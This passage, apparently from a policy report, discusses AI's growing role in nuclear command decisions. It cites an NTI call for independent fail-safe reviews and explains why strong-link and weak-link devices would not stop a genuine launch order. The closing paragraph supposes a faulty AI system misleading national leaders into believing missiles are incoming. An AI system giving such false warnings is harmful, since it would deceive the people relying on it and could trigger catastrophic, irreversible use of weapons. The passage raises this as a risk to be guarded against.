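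The public evidence is even thinner for nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, argues that AI is starting to influence how governments detect threats, interpret warnings and weigh their options in a crisis. Its examples come from conventional wars such as the one in Ukraine, and it doesn't describe any incident in which AI compromised a nuclear weapon. It recommends regular independent reviews, because earlier reviews assumed that technology behaves largely as designed and that people can test it adequately.

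Strong links and weak links prevent a weapon from detonating in a fire or a plane crash, but they are supposed to let it work when a country's leaders order its use. They therefore do little to protect against an attacker, or a faulty AI system, that convinces those leaders that missiles are on the way. The order would be genuine, so every strong link would open as designed.
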